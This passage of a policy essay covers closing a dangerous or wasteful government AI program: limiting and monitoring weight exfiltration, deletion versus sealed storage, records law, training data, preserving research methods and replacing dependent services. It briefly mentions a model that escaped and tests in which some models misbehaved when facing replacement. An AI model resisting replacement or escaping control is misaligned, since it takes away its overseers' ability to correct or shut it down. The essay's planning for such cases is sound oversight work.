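Most of the useful evidence has to come from before the closure. If a site's only outgoing network link could carry no more than 20 gigabytes a day, sending out a 2-terabyte model would take at least 100 days, which would give monitors time to notice. Compression would shorten the transfer, however, and an employee could still carry the model out on a drive. The program could also encrypt every stored copy and hold the keys in secure hardware. Destroying the keys would make all those copies useless, including forgotten backups, but any unencrypted copy would remain usable.

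The government has three main choices for the weights:

| | Deletion | Sealed storage | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can investigators study the model? | No | Yes | Only if the new owner agrees |
| Can someone resume the work? | Only by training the model again | Yes, if the guards allow it | Yes |
| Risk of theft | None from the erased copies | Low, but lasts as long as the storage | Depends on the new owner |
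| Continuing cost to the government | None | Guards and secure equipment | Little or none |

After a model's weights are deleted, anyone who still has the training data, code and enough computers can build a similar model, and this usually gets cheaper over time. Deletion also destroys evidence. Investigators who want to know why a model escaped may need to run it again in a secure laboratory, and officials might favor deletion to hide their own mistakes.

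Sealed storage preserves the evidence, but the stored files could still be stolen. To make misuse harder, the government could split the decryption key among five custodians so that any three could open the files together. None of the custodians should work for the closed program, and they should not all report to the same official.

Records law complicates deletion in the United States. Agencies generally need the National Archives' approval to destroy federal records, and the legal definition of a record covers digital information, so it might well include model weights. The Department of Energy's *Management Advisory Report on Universities Research Association's Documentation and Technical Closeout Activities* (1995), an audit of the Super Collider's records, cites several laws that require the department to make its scientific information available. A law closing a dangerous AI program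 should therefore state whether these duties apply to the program's weights.

Developers may also want to keep their models. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the research value of old models and tests in which some models misbehaved when they faced replacement. A government that had only licensed such a model could erase its own copy but would need a separate legal power to make the developer erase the original.

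The best default for a dangerous model is probably to seal its weights until the investigation ends, then delete them on a set date unless Congress votes to keep them. That gives researchers time to learn from the failure without requiring the government to guard the weights forever. A harmless model from a wasteful program should go to another agency or the public, since deleting it would destroy most of what the program produced.

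### Training data and research methods

A cancelled program needs to sort its training data by owner. Hospitals or tax authorities may have lent records for one purpose only, and publishers may have licensed their texts for a fixed period. The program should return or erase that data, but it also has to check whether the model weights still contain any of it, because models can memorize parts of their training data. Scientific measurements that the government paid for can usually go to other researchers, even if the program failed.

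A cancelled program can easily lose the record of its research methods. When auditors examined the Super Collider's files in 1994, staff had not properly indexed 55,928 (67 percent) of the 82,932 technical documents they had collected. The contractor had also failed to send about a fifth of its finished reports and other products to the Department of Energy's central archive. Managers had discussed a records system for more than three years, but one official said "project termination just caught them undecided on the records management issue." By October 1994 staff had dealt with most of the backlog, but they had not written the documents themselves and may have made mistakes. The National Archives had already advised the department to plan what would happen to a project's records while designing the project.

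An AI program should keep orderly records from the start, including records of failed experiments, so that others don't pay to repeat them. When it closes, it could also pay a few key researchers to stay until they have documented the work and secured the files. Super Collider staff received 60 days' severance pay and a $15,000 allowance, which would be unlikely to persuade a leading AI researcher to delay taking another job.

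If the methods are dangerous, the knowledge that researchers take with them is the hardest thing to control. In 1993 South Africa made it a crime for its citizens to help develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An equally broad ban would be much harder to justify for AI, because researchers use many of the same skills for harmless work. A narrower law could forbid former staff to disclose the program's unpublished methods for building the dangerous model, but other researchers could still discover them on their own.

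### Services that other agencies use

Other agencies may have built the program's models into their daily work, as the Pentagon had with Claude. A closing plan should list every user, a replacement for each service and the longest interruption each user could tolerate.

If the program was cancelled only because it was wasteful, another agency could run its existing models for a few months while users switched to alternatives. Running them would normally take far fewer computers than training new ones, so most of the chips could be sold immediately. The government should set a final date in advance and charge users more each month, because agencies that get a free service will keep asking for extensions.

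A dangerous model has to go offline at once, even if its replacement is worse. Users could return to an older model that had passed its safety tests, or do the work themselves. Some services, such as one that helps run a hospital or a power grid, could not safely stop without warning. Agencies should not let such a service depend on the program until they have shown they can manage without the program.
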